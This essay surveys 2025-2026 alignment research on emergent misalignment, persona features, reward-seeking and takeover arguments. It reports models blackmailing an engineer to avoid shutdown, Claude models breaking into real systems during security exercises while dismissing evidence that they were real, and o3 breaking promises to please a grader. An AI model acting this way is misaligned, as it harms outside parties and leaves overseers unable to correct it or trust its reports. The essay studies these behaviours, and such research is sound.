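Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a small amount of training can change a model's character. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with a security flaw. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and describe the original experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

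*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and that models trained on insecure code mostly did not either when the request said the code was for teaching. The teaching examples contained the same flaws as the other insecure code, but they implied something different about whoever wrote them. A lecturer might write a faulty program for a security class as part of her job, but a contractor who slips the same fault into a client's program is deceiving the client.

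Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not have this effect. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Most answers from such models are still acceptable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained three models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then gave each model 168 unrelated prompts eight times. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time. Someone who asked one or two questions could easily have noticed nothing wrong.

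Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Marks and colleagues note that the pattern also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that the bad advice had brought out a character the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test on one openly available model. Blocking a pattern of this kind throughout the harmful training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero.

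*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful training weakened the patterns linked to empathetic language and to refusing harmful requests, and strengthened those linked to manipulation and mockery. A kind tone and decent conduct therefore tend to decline together in these models, which gives some support to people who trust a friendly manner. But a manipulative character can still sound kind when it needs to.

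Nobody has settled why the effect spreads so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations: training strengthens a bad character already in the model, the model responds to the intentions the examples imply, or the cause lies in the training process itself.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

Emergent misalignment could mean that a model's good character is shallow. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A character that so few examples can restore is probably not deeply rooted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether adding examples of well-behaved AI to pretraining would help. The one model of four that saw these extra examples did behave better at first, but all four became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

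The same experiments can support a more hopeful reading. If learning one bad habit gives a model a generally bad character, learning one good habit might give it a good one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, took a small model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They trained it on 500 good responses to one kind of harmful request, such as help with harassment, along with 500 ordinary helpful responses. The model then also handled other kinds of harmful request better, including kinds that the researchers had carefully removed from the training examples. When the good responses followed a particular moral theory, the model also tended to agree with other statements of that theory.

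Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried something similar at OpenAI on a larger scale. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was about nine percentage points higher. Another version was trained in good conduct only through conversations about health, and it improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming.

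The model with the broader training also held up better when the researchers trained it to give bad medical advice. This conflicts with the result of *Alignment Pretraining*, though the two teams gave their good examples at different stages of training and in different ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues say more work is needed to find the cause of the resistance.

Good and bad conduct can both spread through a model's behavior, so a model's character may be real, with traits that go together, and still be quite easy to replace. Dogs are much more stable. A retriever that learns to steal socks doesn't start biting children. An AI that kept learning after its release would need to be at least as stable as a dog, because it would constantly encounter examples that its makers had not chosen.

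### Polite in conversation, reckless at work

Until about 2025, Anthropic taught Claude good conduct almost entirely through conversations. Tests with invented scenarios showed that Claude did not always apply these lessons when it could act for itself, by sending emails or running programs. In some scenarios, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being switched off. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame gaps in the training. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from fiction. It behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

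Training reduced misconduct most when it included reasons for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI in a similar situation did nothing wrong. This reduced the model's rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about their moral dilemmas worked equally well with far less text. In a separate experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

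Developers can explain things to a model, an advantage that dog breeders don't have with puppies. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Two models received the same training in good conduct but came to hold different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about what their values should be. Observers who had watched only the shared training could not have told the models apart.

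Real incidents in 2026 provided a harsher test. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during computer security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found two faults in the models' conduct. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real when it stood in the way of the task. The second was recklessness, in which a model continued the task even though this might harm other people. The company found no attempt to hide anything and no sign of goals beyond the exercise. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to carry out an attack.

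The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. This looks like concern for others, but the model kept going in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

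Anthropic then built an imitation of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. These figures probably overstate the danger, since Anthropic designed the test to provoke bad behaviour. The surroundings really were simulated this time, and in every harmful run the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake.

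The models were courteous to the person they were talking to, but the harm fell on people outside the conversation. Similarly, a builder may be charming to his client and still knock down a neighbour's wall, having persuaded himself that it belongs to the client. His manners towards the client reveal little about how he will treat the neighbour. The models also showed no sign of anger or a wish to hurt. A calm temper prevents reactive aggression, but the models were taking deliberate steps towards an aim, and they seem to have given too little weight to the people affected.

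The models' statements were also poor evidence of their motives. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this largely on the models' repeated statements to that effect in their written reasoning. In September, the company said it had relied too heavily on those statements.

Anthropic also says that it chose between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The other was trained without those tasks and had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on tests of conduct. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour.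 This is a problem for anyone who expects the market to breed good AI as shepherds bred good dogs, because even experts chose the more pleasant version without seeing what it lacked.

### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, the rewards often come from an automated grader that scores what a model does. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good conduct, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it learned.

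In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish caring about what developers want from caring about a score. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model cared only about what its developers wanted, and the second if it cared only about its score.

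They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's model o3. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
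| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was far more sensitive to what it thought would earn a good score. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose, on average, across 14 programming tests in which the choice was only a matter of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its responses to other authorities changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

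These results have important limits. The run included no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. The tests mostly involved programming. The invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since at the earlier stage both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before it read any of the documents.

Still, someone who met only the later model that expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its word 91 per cent of the time, and would probably have called it trustworthy. Joshua Fox would call this instrumental benevolence, since it lasts only while it is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model might do well on every test of good conduct but behave differently when nobody was grading it, or when grades no longer mattered to it. Their warning could also apply to Jagadeesh and colleagues' encouraging results,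 because a model good at guessing what tests reward would improve on many of them at once.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehavior in today's AI increasingly looks like an attempt to score well, though the attempts are still somewhat incoherent. A model like that treats people well or badly depending on what it thinks will count as success, not out of kindness or cruelty.

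### Byrnes's argument that mildness comes from imitation

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, accepts that today's language models are mostly mild. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that this is little evidence of what artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be like, because the mildness comes from how these models work, and a superintelligence would have to work differently.

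Byrnes starts from the fact that impressive achievements need an explanation. An AI could not build up companies for years or invent new sciences by choosing actions at random. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled people, or it may want certain results and search for actions that bring them about.

An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But search selects whatever works. Byrnes says that it turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a drive to make that happiness as certain as possible, perhaps with drugs, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He points out that programmers who built search-based systems before language models became dominant found them similarly ruthless unless someone worked to prevent it.

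Byrnes then argues that if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people already know, and somebody will build a superintelligence by another method that relies on search. If developers do turn language models into a superintelligence, he argues, they will have done it by adding powerful search. He expects either kind of superintelligence to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

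To explain what he thinks imitation can't do, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in it would invent new sciences, as our ancestors did without any teacher, but he thinks today's kind of language model could not. To do so, the models would have to keep changing themselves in light of what they discovered, and he argues that some measure of success would have to determine which changes were kept. He believes that after enough centuries this measure would have shaped nearly everything in the models, leaving little of the human kindness they started with.

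The argument applies more to machines than to the retriever. Byrnes says that evolution gave people social instincts that keep them from pursuing results ruthlessly. Dogs presumably have such instincts too. He thinks a goal-directed mind can avoid being ruthless, but that nobody yet knows how to build the machine equivalent of those instincts.

### Replies to Byrnes, and the evidence from recent models

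Several commenters on the essay thought Byrnes had left out the possibility that a language model's wants, which search needs as a starting point, could come from the human characters it has learned. One was moderately optimistic that training could give such an AI the character of a good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious aims but won't do anything very dangerous to achieve them. Developers could continue this training while the AI learned, so that its character would not fade. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. The commenter thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence.

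Byrnes answered that people who study language models tend to assume somebody will solve the problem of endless learning, without asking what would guide that learning. The challenge is fair, but his own answer assumes that a measure of success would displace everything else. Whether it did would depend on how much weight developers gave to character, and on whether an AI that pleased graders well had acquired that character or only learned to display it.

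Byrnes's dilemma also treats imitation and search as more separate than they are in today's models, which developers already train with both pretraining on human text and a great deal of reinforcement learning. He knows this, but he thinks that language models get almost all their abilities from pretraining. One commenter objected that the share of reinforcement learning keeps growing.

Recent models provide some evidence about the limits he says they have. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. A model can't copy the answer to such a problem from human writing, because nobody has written it down.

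This is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people already know. It does not settle what would happen in Byrnes's sealed box, because people had already posed those problems, and inventing a whole new science without human help is a larger task.

The security incidents of 2026 bear on the second half of Byrnes's dilemma. The models worked on their exercises for between about 10 and 34 hours at a time, and Mythos 5 looked for another way when its first attempts failed. Language models therefore already do some of the goal-directed search that Byrnes associates with ruthlessness. If reinforcement learning supplied part of that ability, his argument implies that more of this training should make models more ruthless. The evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found a change in roughly that direction. But when Anthropic measured biased reasoning in Claude Opus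 5 at three stages of reinforcement learning, on a scale from 1 to 10, the average fell from about 4.4 to 1.7. In another experiment, Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of tasks that rewarded good conduct. Its average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

The o3 run had no safety training and the Claude runs did, so the effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend heavily on what it rewards. This is more encouraging than Byrnes's argument would suggest. But the evidence comes from models that people can still test and correct, and the lower scores on a company's own test could be partly due to a model learning what such tests reward.

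### Amodei's middle position

In his essay, Amodei argues that AI could turn against people even though companies train it to follow instructions. He says that models have already shown deception, blackmail, obsessions and cheating, and that training a model is more like "growing" something than building it. He also rejects the belief that disaster is inevitable.

Amodei also disagrees with people who think that powerful AI will almost certainly seize control because power is useful for nearly any goal. He thinks this argument from instrumental convergence wrongly assumes that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with perfect consistency. Real models, he says, inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining, and post-training selects among these more than it gives the model a new goal. Marks and colleagues, who work at his company, hold a similar view. The company also sells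 the models whose safety is in question, which is a reason to judge his claims by his evidence more than by his confidence.

His own worry is less specific. Models develop many strange, unintended behaviours, some of which will be persistent and some destructive, and a very capable model with both kinds could endanger everyone. He imagines two cases, neither of which requires an AI to want power or dislike people. In one, an AI reads about the treatment of animals and decides that humanity deserves to die. In the other, an AI concludes that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating all the other players. The second case resembles the incidents that Anthropic later described, in which models treated real systems as part of an exercise.

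Amodei's account offers some hope to people who want to give AI a gentle character, because a model that learns from people can draw on human kindness. It can also draw on everything else people have written about themselves, including their cruelty, ambition and self-deception. He adds that models can behave differently in different circumstances, so a dangerous trait might appear during training and remain hidden in tests or small-scale use. Dogs can also surprise their owners, but a model, unlike a dog, may have read about the test it is given.
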